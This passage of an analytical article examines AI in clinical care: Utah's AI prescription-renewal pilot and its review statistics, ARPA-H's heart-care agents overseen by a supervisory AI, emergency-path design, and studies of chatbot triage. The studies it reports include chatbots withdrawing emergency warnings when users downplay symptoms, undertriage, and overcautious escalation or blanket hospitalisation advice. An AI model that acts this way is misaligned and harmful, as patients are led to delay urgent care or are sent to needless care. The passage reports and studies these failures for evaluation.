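These checks are strong against fraud and outdated doses but weaker against problems that appear in neither the pharmacy data nor the patient's answers. Suppose the woman with a potassium of 5.8 asks for more lisinopril without having opened her test result. The bottle is genuine, Surescripts shows the same dose, and she truthfully reports no side effects. The process won't reveal her potassium level unless the AI requires the result of the monitoring test it asks about.

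A failed check can also leave a patient without the right help. If the AI cannot read the label or match the name, it tells her it cannot help and gives her an email address for technical support. A patient with a torn label and two tablets left needs a clinician or pharmacist more than technical support.

Under the contract, the licensing division also agreed not to discipline clinicians whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber and who have no direct contact with the patient. Once review before dispensing ends, a prescription could carry the name of a doctor who has never seen the case. To partly address this, Doctronic must tell pharmacists which renewals come from the AI and give them a direct way to reach the company's physicians.

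### Escalation and the three review phases

Under part 3B of the contract's Schedule B, a pharmacist can send any AI renewal to a Doctronic physician, and a patient can ask for a physician at any point. The AI must also escalate a case when it exceeds preset complexity thresholds, when information conflicts, or when the patient may have a complication from the medicine. Part 3B doesn't specify the thresholds or a deadline for the physician's answer, although a later part provides for immediate attention in urgent cases.

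Part 3C describes three phases of review. The last column of the table shows the highest true rate of serious errors consistent with finding none.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Rate still possible after no serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy | 1.2% |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards | 0.3% |
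| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Depends on the number reviewed |

Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that doctors were reviewing the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class, but the contract sets the number at 250 patients in total, whatever they take. The permitted medicines fall into nine classes, so a count by class would have required 2,250 reviews. With 250 patients spread over 192 medicines, physicians may review only one prescription for some drugs, or none, before Phase One ends.

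The contract lists measures, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no thresholds for them. Utah was stricter with Legion Health, a company whose AI renews prescriptions for some psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with Legion's AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests (at most four disagreements) and more than 99% of the next 1,000 (at most nine).

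### What 250 cases without a serious error prove

If serious errors occur at a true rate *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that a clean record still allows, with 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

If reviewers find no serious errors in 250 cases, the 95% upper limit on the serious error rate is about 1.2%. For 1,000 cases, it is 0.3%. Across 100,000 renewals, those rates would mean 1,200 and 300 serious errors. The true rate may be far lower, but the reviews alone could not show that. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without a serious error.

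The evidence for a single drug is much weaker. If ten of the 250 patients take apixaban, a blood thinner, and none of them has a serious error, the true rate of serious errors for apixaban could still be as high as 26%. Hundreds of correct renewals of vitamin D and allergy tablets are weak evidence that apixaban will be renewed correctly.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If Doctronic's reviewers missed two thirds of them, as physicians did in the planted-error experiment, the true rate could be as high as about 3.6% even after 250 apparently clean cases. And the result applies only to the version of the software the physicians reviewed, because a new model or a looser threshold could change the error rate.

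Phase Three, in which reviewers check a 5% sample of renewals, would find rare faults slowly. If Doctronic handled 2,000 renewals a month and one in 1,000 had a certain fault, there would be two such cases a month, and reviewers would see one about every ten months. A better sample would include a larger share of blood thinner renewals than of vitamin renewals.

### The medical board's call for suspension

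On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the programme immediately. They had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. They argued mainly that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary, and look for side effects and new drug interactions. Without this review, a patient may stay on an outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

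The state refused the next day. The heads of the Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the AI office replied in the division's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that physicians were still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so the pilot was already operating at the standard of care. They said that practising clinicians had reviewed the plan before launch and that the AI office could change or cancel it at any time. Doctronic would also have to demonstrate consistent safety in Phase One before Phase Two could start. They invited the board to review the data with them.

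This reply was a good reason not to stop the pilot that week, because a physician checked the AI's work before it reached the patient. But the board objected to renewals without a clinician's reassessment, which Phases Two and Three would allow. Even in Phase One, the physicians mostly work from what the AI has collected rather than reassessing the patient from scratch.

Other doctors' groups sided with the board. The American College of Physicians, which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and students, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. John Whyte of the American Medical Association told Fortune (2026) that medicine depends on judgment, context and accountability as well as on getting the answer. Public Citizen's principles would also require every renewal to be attributable to a licensed clinician.

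Supporters argue that the existing system already harms people. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that patients' failure to take their medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from friction in getting a prescription (Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). A renewal service could prevent less than that share, because Pavelle's examples of friction include people who cannot afford the medicine. Still, a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets and cannot get an appointment for weeks is at risk, and her doctor might have renewed the prescription without speaking to her.

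Before launch, Doctronic had little evidence on how well its AI handled prescription renewals. Its proposal cited a study comparing the AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, where their treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases. Both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study. Urgent-care visits usually concern a new complaint, while a renewal often depends on how a patient's kidneys, blood pressure or mood have changed since the last prescription.

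### The May memorandum on records

Critics had also pointed out that the AI did not have patients' full medical records. In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) conceded that a health record shows things that pharmacy data does not, including laboratory results, blood pressure trends, new diagnoses and a doctor's decision to stop a drug. It considered three options:

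- **Option A.** Doctronic could issue an AI renewal only after retrieving the patient's record from another provider or after the patient agreed to a free video visit.
- **Option B.** Doctronic would recommend one or the other on the patient's first or second visit to the platform. Patients could decline both and still get a renewal, but Doctronic would record why.
- **Option C.** Nothing would change.

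The Office recommended Option B. It pointed out that many ordinary renewals also happen without a full record. Doctors covering for colleagues approve refills in bulk with limited review, telehealth companies renew medicines for patients they don't know, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days' supply, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. Requiring full records would hold the AI to a higher standard than these services. It would also reduce access for some patients. The memorandum cites an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

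The comparison shows that missing records are common, but not that they are harmless. The Office acknowledged that emergency doctors can examine the patient, that pharmacists often know the customer, and that missing information matters most in long-term illness. Option A also provided for people without a doctor, who could take the free video visit.

The Office's other main argument was that the list of medicines already excluded those that need routine laboratory monitoring. The contract seems to contradict this, because its list includes lisinopril, metformin, levothyroxine and spironolactone, and doctors normally order periodic blood tests for patients on all four. Elsewhere in the memorandum, the Office named kidney tests as relevant to metformin. The case for Option B would be stronger if it required a recent test result for such drugs but not for others.

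For a few drugs the Office did propose rules of that kind:

- Doctronic should remove flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and other drugs of its type from the list.
- Before each refill of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the AI should ask about bleeding, signs of a brain haemorrhage, interacting painkillers and planned procedures. Any "yes" goes to a physician. The first fill lasts 30 days, a physician sees the patient at about day 90, and recent laboratory values must be on file.
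- The AI should never renew a short, tapering course of steroids. Long-term prednisone requires a physician visit at day 60 and then every three months.
- The diuretic chlorthalidone requires a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90.

These rules turn part of the pilot into an approved protocol, with conditions that software can check. The Office also wanted Doctronic to delete a term of service stating that the company could not be liable for malpractice, and to exempt renewals in the pilot from a damages cap that could be as low as $200.

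The State of Utah later told the medical board in a presentation, *Healthcare AI*, that it had removed one drug, tightened record requirements, clarified the process for certain drugs and updated the liability terms. The presentation also listed an independent check of Doctronic's data.

### Results and the latest phase

In May, Utah published results for the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. Physicians thought 69% of the escalations were appropriate and 31% overcautious.

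At these rates, the AI would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests, and the reviewer would hold back about 65 of those renewals. The AI would escalate the other 280 requests, about 87 of them unnecessarily. It would therefore cause needless delay more often than it would recommend a doubtful renewal. But in Phase Two or Three, all of the roughly 65 doubtful renewals would go to the pharmacy before a physician saw them.

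A second physician reviewed the cases in which the first wanted more information. Fierce Healthcare reported that in 97% of cases at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate. The second review could only raise the rate of agreement with the AI, because it covered only cases where the first physician had disagreed. A fairer test would send a random sample of both agreements and disagreements to a second physician who did not know what the AI or the first physician had decided.

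Agreement is also a weak measure of safety here. The physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never learned about a potassium level of 5.8, the physician might approve the lisinopril too, and the case would count as agreement. The sample was small. Doctronic's 91% would not have met Legion's standard of more than 98%, though the two programmes may count agreement differently.

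After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported any serious safety incidents to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in its disagreement cases between none and minor-to-moderate. Outside testers who attacked the system found potential weaknesses. The Office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely, but it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. These reports may miss some harm, because Doctronic has to report only the harm it becomes aware of, and a patient who ends up in hospital may never tell the company.

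Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in Phase One about seven months after launch. That is a long time to reach 250 patients, so either few people in Utah had used it or the state had kept full review for longer than the contract requires. The same article describes Phase Two as a 10% sample, while the contract requires physicians to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients. The terms may have changed, since the head of the AI office can amend the plan in writing. A 10% sample would cut 1,000 reviews to about 100, and even if those turned up no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

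Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law and a member of the state's advisory group on health AI, said that most of the medicines in the pilot are low-risk. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she worries about scope creep, in which approval of one use soon leads to much wider use. Utah has moved quickly since January. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by 9 October the state also had pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on. The state has asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals. Pavelle hopes to add injectable medicines to Doctronic's list once the system has proved safe.

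### ADVOCATE and AI that adjusts heart medicines

The US Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) is funding AI systems that, unlike Doctronic's, would be allowed to change a dose. Its ADVOCATE programme aims to build an AI agent that provides care between visits to people who have heart failure or have had a heart attack. A second AI would supervise the agent.

Heart failure is a plausible place to try this. Doctors usually start the medicines at low doses and raise them step by step over weeks, while checking blood pressure, kidney function and potassium. If appointments are months apart, patients can stay on a less effective starting dose. Nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist, and ARPA-H lists delayed dose increases among the consequences of relying on scarce specialist visits.

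ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), the January call for proposals, sets out what the heart agent must do. A clinician will "prescribe" it to a patient, and the clinic or hospital will decide which activities to allow. It must combine the patient's health record with readings from wearable devices, answer questions, suggest diagnoses and bring in the clinical team when necessary. It will also manage prescription orders and change existing prescriptions by itself for high blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart failure and atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder.

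ARPA-H classifies some of these functions as high-risk and requires continuous monitoring. The heart agent must send its data to the supervisory agent, which will monitor its output in real time and be able to control it. Developers must also seek authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, and ARPA-H excludes any product not meant for that authorization. Utah instead waived its own rules, and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

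ARPA-H has selected six teams for the four-year, $62.7 million programme:

| Team | Role |
|---|---|
| Atman Health | Heart agent that patients talk to, built on a clinical decision engine |
| Tempus AI | Heart agent that extends the company's patient app, Olivia |
| Updoc | Heart agent whose actions must pass a set of rules built by clinicians |
| Stanford University | Supervisory agent |
| Duke University | Tests in five health systems and at rural sites |
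| Kaiser Permanente | Deployment across 21 medical centers and more than 260 clinics |

The heart agent developers have 24 months from the award of their contracts to submit an application to the FDA. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will independently evaluate technical performance and clinical outcomes. Kaiser plans to run the agents in "shadow mode", which normally means that the software makes decisions but doesn't carry them out, so staff can compare them with what clinicians did. Randomized trials will then compare the heart agent with usual care. These could show whether patients do better with the agent, which Utah's agreement rates cannot show.

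Updoc's design comes closest to the approved protocol in the insulin trial. Its language model handles the conversation, but a separate set of rules checks every proposed action against approved protocols before the system carries it out. If the model proposes doubling a dose when the protocol allows only a 25% increase, the rules block the change. The rules cannot correct a false reading, so a patient whose blood pressure cuff fits badly could still get a wrong dose that the protocol allows.

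Stanford's supervisor works in three stages, each using more computing power than the last. It filters out unusual cases, applies written rules, and then has an auditing agent research the question in depth and give reasons that a person can inspect. This should make it affordable to monitor many patients, but the supervisor could miss a dangerous change that looks ordinary. For example, raising spironolactone by one normal step is routine, but it can be dangerous if the patient's last potassium test was eight months ago. The supervisor would catch this only if someone had written a rule about the age of the test or the case reached the auditing agent.

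One argument for letting the agent act alone is that clinicians are scarce. ARPA-H expects greater autonomy to have more impact for this reason, and estimates that success would save $28 billion a year in heart failure alone. An agent that receives daily weights and blood pressures may also have more current information about a patient than a cardiologist who sees her twice a year. But a change gives the patient a dose she has not taken before, while a renewal usually continues one she has taken for months. The doctors who objected to Doctronic's renewals therefore have a stronger case against letting an agent change doses alone, unless the trials show that patients do better.

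The NOHARM results for mixed models suggest that a second AI may catch mistakes the heart agent would miss in its own work. A separate team is building ADVOCATE's supervisor, but the supervisor could still miss the same mistakes as the heart agent if both run on the same underlying model.

People will also have to receive the supervisor's warnings. If a health system had 10,000 patients on the agent and the supervisor flagged 1% of them each day, clinicians would have 100 cases to deal with. Some could wait until the next morning, but a patient with a fast heartbeat and rising potassium could not.

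## Emergency paths

The limits on templates, drafted replies and care plans all make the system wait for a clinician, but in an emergency, waiting can kill the patient. An emergency path therefore requires the system to tell the patient to call for help at once, before any clinician has seen the case. The system still must not manage the emergency, so it may not look for the cause, suggest a treatment or decide that the patient can stay at home.

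"Call 911 now" counts as individualized advice under Google's definition because it recommends an action to one person. A guardrail that applied the definition literally could replace that instruction with a message that a doctor will reply, so developers have to write an explicit exception. An unnecessary call usually does less harm than a late one, which supports the exception, and clinicians can approve it in advance, like a standing order.

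A chatbot needs an emergency path even if its maker tells people not to use it in emergencies. Digital Health Insights' *Guidance for patient use of AI is in the works* (2026) reports that a group drafting a guide for users has provisionally made medical emergencies a "red line". Avoiding chatbots in an emergency is good advice for someone who knows she is having a heart attack, but many people ask a chatbot because they can't tell whether their symptoms are an emergency.

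### The path step by step

At 10:30 on Friday night, the woman with a potassium of 5.8 wrote that her legs felt weak and her heart was fluttering. A clinic-run system would take her through seven steps.

1. The system checks every message for red flags, together with the earlier conversation and the record, which holds her potassium result. The list of red flags has to be broad. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026), a study of triage conversations, uses categories that include suspected stroke or sepsis, dangerous vital signs, high-risk injuries such as a long fall, and vague warnings such as feeling unwell without being able to say where.

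2. It stops the ordinary conversation. It discusses no causes, sends no template about repeat tests and offers no appointment. It also withdraws any draft reply still in the approval queue.

3. It gives one instruction, with the emergency number for the place where she is: 911 in the United States, 999 or 112 in the United Kingdom, 112 across the European Union.

4. If the clinic has someone on duty, the system connects her to that person. The instruction to call 911 doesn't depend on anyone answering.

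5. It asks whether she can act. She may be alone, too weak to reach the door, or without a working phone. If she can't call, the system tells the staff member, who can call for her.

6. It alerts the clinician responsible for her care and passes on her message, the potassium result, her medicines and her location.

7. It records what triggered the path, what she saw, who answered and when, and whether anyone confirmed that she got help.

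The third step might produce this message, which the clinic's doctors would have approved beforehand:

> Call 911 now. Your potassium result was high, and weakness with a fluttering heart can mean a dangerous heart rhythm. Do not drive yourself. Can you make the call?

A clinic may want to allow a few treatments in an emergency message. If a patient with a severe allergy has an adrenaline pen for this situation, telling her to use it follows her existing care plan, and a doctor can approve that instruction in advance. The 911 dispatcher should handle any other treatment advice and can talk the caller through first aid.

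A general chatbot can do only the first three steps and ask the question in the fifth, so its usefulness in an emergency depends on whether it recognizes the emergency and how clearly it tells the user.

### Suicidal crises and critical results

A person in a suicidal crisis may not want help, or may fear what will happen if she admits to a plan. The system should stop the ordinary conversation without making her feel shut out. In the United States, it would direct her to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, which takes calls and texts, or to 911 if she has already hurt herself. A live handover to a person matters more here than in most physical emergencies, because someone given only a phone number can close the window without calling.

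Chatbots seem to recognize danger better than they respond to it. *Large language models for late-life depression* tested ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao on cases of depression in older people. The chatbots recognized all the warning signs in 80%, 70% and 57% of the relevant responses, respectively. In the 30 responses that needed a crisis response, only 40%, 27% and 13% contained a complete one. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* offers a way to score responses to danger, which its developers tried on six commercial AI products. The developers found that earlier tools for rating health apps lacked the detail to judge crisis support.

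Critical test results also start the emergency path, often when the patient isn't in a conversation with the system. Templates exclude such values, so for a potassium of 6.4 the system would first alert the on-call clinician, who would phone the patient. If the patient were chatting with the system then, it would give her the clinic's emergency message without waiting for the call. The clinic also needs each patient's current phone number, a second contact, and a rule for when to ask the police or an ambulance crew to check on someone who doesn't answer.

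### The arithmetic of detection

A detector's sensitivity is the share of emergencies that trigger it, and its specificity is the share of other conversations that don't trigger it. Suppose a clinic's system has 10,000 conversations, 50 of them emergencies, and the detector has 95% sensitivity and 97% specificity.

It will catch 0.95 × 50 = 47.5 emergencies and miss two or three. It will also raise an alarm in 3% of the other 9,950 conversations, which is about 299. Of roughly 346 alarms, 47.5 are real, or about one in seven. In general, if *p* is the share of conversations that are emergencies, the share of alarms that are real is

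sensitivity × *p* ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

Most alarms are false because emergencies are rare. If only five of the 10,000 conversations were emergencies, which might be more realistic for a chatbot that also answers questions about diets, about one in 64 of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Each week, 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health. Even if each person had only one conversation, a specificity of 97% would mean around nine million false alarms a week.

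Developers can move the threshold to reduce one kind of error, but this increases the other. The invented settings below illustrate the size of this tradeoff for the clinic with 50 emergencies.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Emergencies missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.5% | 10 | 50 | Nearly half |
| 95% | 97% | 2 to 3 | 299 | 1 in 7 |
| 99% | 90% | 0 or 1 | 995 | 1 in 21 |

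Checking every turn makes a false alarm more likely over a whole conversation. If the detector had a 3% chance of a false alarm at each turn, and the turns were independent, a ten-turn conversation would have a 26% chance of at least one. Keeping the rate at 3% for the whole conversation would require a rate of about 0.3% per turn. A vendor that quotes a specificity should therefore say whether it applies to messages or conversations.

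The assumed detector is also better than some real ones. Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, tested 16 models that give a probability for each level of urgency instead of writing text. The best model, using only a user's demographics, main complaints, risk factors and answers about red flags, had an AUROC of 0.87 for emergencies, meaning it would score a randomly chosen emergency higher than a randomly chosen non-emergency 87% of the time.

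If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, such a model would have a specificity of only about 48% at a sensitivity of 95%. In the clinic's 10,000 conversations, it would raise about 5,200 false alarms. The detector in the worked example would need an AUROC of about 0.99. Bontrup proposes a more modest use, in which the model classifies the clear cases early and the system asks everyone else more questions. With a 5% margin of error, the model could classify about half of users as emergencies or non-emergencies.

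### What each kind of error costs

Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, describe undertriage and overtriage as unequal errors. Undertriage can delay treatment for a collapsed lung or a clot in the lung, while overtriage more often leads to anxiety, needless emergency visits and pressure on health services.

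A clinic that is willing to put numbers on these harms can work out when to send someone to the emergency department. The visit is worthwhile when the chance of a real emergency, multiplied by the harm of missing it, exceeds the chance of a false alarm, multiplied by the harm of a needless visit. If one alarm in seven is real, missing an emergency has to be more than six times as bad as a needless visit. Most people would easily accept that for a heart attack. But one in seven is an average over strong and weak alarms. If the weakest are real only once in 100 times, a miss has to be more than 99 times as bad to justify sending people in for them.

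Overtriage can also cause undertriage later. A patient who pays for an ambulance and learns that she had indigestion may ignore the next warning. Someone who mentions a passing thought of suicide and then finds police at the door may not mention such thoughts again. A system that treats everyone as an emergency has perfect sensitivity but is useless for triage, because it doesn't distinguish urgent cases from others. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of mostly older models, cites a study in which GPT-4o recommended hospitalization for every veteran in the test cases, regardless of how acute the risk was.

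A clinic can reduce false alarms by asking follow-up questions when the warning signs are weak. A report of crushing chest pain should trigger an immediate instruction to call 911, but "My chest feels a bit odd" could first prompt one or two fixed questions about breathlessness and spreading pain. Suppose such questions cleared 80% of the false alarms and wrongly cleared 2% of the real ones. The clinic's 299 false alarms would fall to 60, but it would miss about one more emergency. Whether that is acceptable depends on which emergency it is, so the strongest red flags should skip the questions.

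### The ChatGPT Health study

The best-known test of a consumer product's emergency advice, a study of ChatGPT Health, appeared in Nature Medicine on 23 February 2026, less than seven weeks after the product became available to early users. Ashwin Ramaswamy led the study at Mount Sinai's medical school in New York, and the health system's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* summarizes it.

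The researchers wrote 60 scenarios across 21 specialties. Using guidelines from 56 medical societies, three physicians independently set the correct level of urgency for each one, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately. The researchers then tested each scenario under 16 conditions, which produced 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and gender, barriers to care such as lack of insurance, and whether someone in the scenario played down the symptoms.

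ChatGPT Health undertriaged 52% of the emergencies. It handled textbook cases such as stroke and severe allergic reactions well, but in one asthma scenario it identified early signs of respiratory failure and still advised waiting. Lin reports that it also overtriaged 65% of the non-urgent cases. These patients only needed to rest at home, but Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that ChatGPT Health advised steps like booking a doctor's appointment, though never a trip to the emergency room.

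When symptoms were played down, the odds of less urgent advice were 11.7 times as high, according to heise online's *ChatGPT Health*. Race and gender made no statistically significant difference.

ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a "Help is available" banner with the 988 line when a user is at risk of suicide. The banner appeared in only four of 14 scenarios involving suicidal thoughts. It appeared more reliably when the patient had no particular method in mind than when the patient named one, although naming a method normally signals greater danger. A clinic could not fix this by changing the threshold, because a detector that ranks cases in the wrong order produces more false alarms and more misses at any setting.

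OpenAI's spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold" and gave a misleading picture of its real performance. Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026) reported that the company also argued that people use the product over several turns, with follow-up questions. But the researchers had given the chatbot clean clinical information, and they thought it unlikely to do better with the incomplete messages that patients send.

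### What the 52% consists of

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) re-examined the released data in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. Only four of the 60 scenarios had "emergency department now" as the single acceptable answer. They covered two emergencies, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. Each emergency appeared once with measurements and once with symptoms only. Testing these four scenarios under 16 conditions gave 64 responses, and the 52% figure comes from the 33 that were not urgent enough.

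The calculation therefore excluded the textbook emergencies that ChatGPT Health got right, such as stroke. Of the 33 failures behind the headline figure, 28 came from the asthma pair. The other five were among the 32 responses on ketoacidosis, so ChatGPT Health sent those patients to the emergency department about 84% of the time. A physician who audited part of the new study did not agree that the asthma case needed the emergency department.

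Fraile Navarro and colleagues then ran the 60 scenarios on six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. ChatGPT Health was not available in their region. In the original study, the chatbot had to choose one of four letters and could not ask questions. The new team kept that format in one test. In others, they rewrote the scenarios in a patient's words and had the models answer either freely or with one letter. The table shows how many of 12 responses recommended the emergency department. Ranges appear where the two AI judges that classified the free answers disagreed.

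| Scenario | Original format | Patient's words, free answer | Patient's words, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis with laboratory results | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 | 3 to 6 | 12 |
| Asthma with measurements | 12 | 7 to 8 | 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Undertriage overall | 17% | 50% | 21% |

The free-form answers were less reckless than the 50% figure implies. In the ketoacidosis case without laboratory results, the models typically responded that the symptoms looked like ketoacidosis and that the patient should check glucose and ketones now, then go to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't check. The judges had to reduce each answer to one category and often chose "within 24 to 48 hours".

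So OpenAI's criticism of the format was fair, and the 52% is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT misses emergencies. This doesn't show that the free answers are good enough for an emergency path. Across all 60 scenarios, 60% of the free answers made going to hospital depend on information the model didn't have, and a sick person has to read that condition, carry out the check and interpret the result. The retest also didn't test the crisis banner, so the original study's most worrying finding still stands for the version that Ramaswamy's team tested.

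OpenAI has since replaced the models behind the product. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.5 Instant, the model for free users, was better at recognizing when someone may need urgent care. Physicians compared its answers with those of older models and with answers that other physicians had written with unlimited time and internet access, and found fewer cases of missed red flags or missing referrals in GPT-5.5 Instant's answers than in either group. This is encouraging, but OpenAI gave no rate for emergencies alone, either in that report or in its July launch statement. The day before the launch, a lawsuit asked a California court to halt the product until independent auditors could verify its safety, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit* (2026).

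### Red flags in newer tests

Xiao and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 through the ordinary ChatGPT website in July 2026, along with Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1. They asked 150 questions about breathing and lung problems as a patient would, and respiratory physicians graded the answers without knowing which model had written them. Fifty of the questions described situations that needed an ambulance or the emergency department immediately. ChatGPT advised less urgent care than needed in four of the 50 (8%), Gemini in eight (16%) and Grok in 11 (22%).

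ChatGPT recommended an acceptable level of care for 84% of the 50 questions, Gemini for 72% and Grok for 62%. The remaining answers were neither acceptable nor counted as undertriage. If only acceptable answers count as catching the emergency, ChatGPT's sensitivity was 84%, well below the 95% in the worked example, though a sample of 50 leaves a margin of about ten points either way. A third of the questions were emergencies, far more than in real use, so the study cannot show how many false alarms a clinic would face. When the researchers repeated every question about ten days later, the clinical content of ChatGPT's answers stayed consistent for 94% of questions and Grok's for 85%, so a patient could get different advice depending on when they asked.

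Newer chatbots mostly err on the side of caution in psychiatric triage. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave each chatbot 112 cases at four levels of urgency. In 97% of all errors, the chatbots overestimated the urgency. They chose the right level only about 20% of the time for cases that needed an assessment within a week. They underestimated the urgency in 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%), each time advising assessment within 24 to 48 hours.

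In the missed cases, the chatbots' responses often identified that a person was deteriorating badly or could no longer protect themselves, but assigned the lower level because the person had no active suicidal intent or wasn't violent. A detector whose red flags are built around suicidal intent and violence would miss such cases too. The model's stated confidence wouldn't help a clinic find them, because the chatbots reported high confidence in all 23.

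The chatbot received each case as one complete message, with a median length of 564 words, but few people in crisis write messages that long and complete. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji argues that the real test of patient-facing systems is triage in practice, where human clinicians still do better.

The instructions given with a question can change whether an AI model advises urgent care. Gökmen, Maden and Zengin (2026), in *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes*, gave ChatGPT (GPT-5.2 Instant) 24 cases with red flags such as an infected joint or a damaged blood vessel. They submitted each case three times, telling the model in turn that it was answering a patient, supporting a general physician or supporting an orthopaedic surgeon. It failed to advise urgent assessment in 10 of the 24 cases for patients (41.7%), six for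 general physicians (25.0%) and three for surgeons (12.5%).

The facts were identical, so the model must have had the knowledge to flag at least some of the cases it missed for patients. The prompt for patients also asked for friendly language, which may have softened the warning. The exact percentages are unreliable because there were only 24 cases, with one attempt at each. Still, the result suggests that a simple change could help. One model would talk to the patient, and a second would get the same conversation with instructions written for a triage clinician. The second model would only decide whether to start the emergency path.

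The same study changed one risk-related detail in each of 20 cases to see whether the advice moved in the right direction, and in six cases it did not. A clinic can test its own red flags the same way, for example by adding a fever to a case of joint pain and checking that the emergency path starts.

### How the path itself fails

Even when a detector works perfectly, the patient may get no help, most simply because nobody answers the alarm. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) found that most health conversations with ChatGPT in the United States take place outside 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. If a clinic's patients behave similarly, most alarms will come when the fewest staff are working. With 10,000 conversations a month, the detector in the worked example would raise 11 or 12 alarms a day, and one nurse at night might get two at once. If no one answers within a minute or so, the system should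 tell the patient and repeat the instruction to call 911, and it must never leave "Connecting you to a nurse" on the screen as the last message.

The second failure is a wrong location. The record holds a home address, but the patient may be on holiday. A VPN can make an internet connection appear to come from another country. The patient may be writing about her father, who lives three states away. If she calls 911 herself, she reaches her local centre, which has to transfer the call. The system can ask where the person in danger is, but only after giving the number for the most probable place. The numbers should come from a maintained table, because a language model may offer 911 to a user in Kenya.

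A warning can also be useless if the advice that follows contradicts it. ChatGPT Health's asthma answer included the signs of respiratory failure but ended by advising the user to wait. A frightened person skimming five paragraphs will probably remember the advice. Showing only the fixed instruction on the screen prevents this, and ordinary code can enforce that more reliably than asking the model to be clear.

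The hardest failure to prevent develops over many turns of conversation. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra et al., 2026) studied three health chatbots on WhatsApp: one for hearing problems in South Africa, one for women with diabetes in Kenya and one for lung rehabilitation in India. A second AI played the users, using the real users' languages and sharing their money worries. Conversations lasted up to ten turns, with more than 5,000 turns in all. The chatbots ran on either a medical model, MedGemma, or a general one, ChatGPT or Claude.

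With both kinds of model, the chatbots recognized emergencies at first but withdrew the warning when users played the symptoms down. The users gave reasons for not going to hospital but no new medical facts. One chatbot agreed with a pregnant user that vaginal bleeding was not a problem because it had followed intercourse. Another accepted that a child with an ear infection, a new bad headache and sensitivity to light could wait until morning, although these can be signs of meningitis. A third agreed that reduced fetal movements at 32 weeks of pregnancy could be normal because babies sleep a lot.

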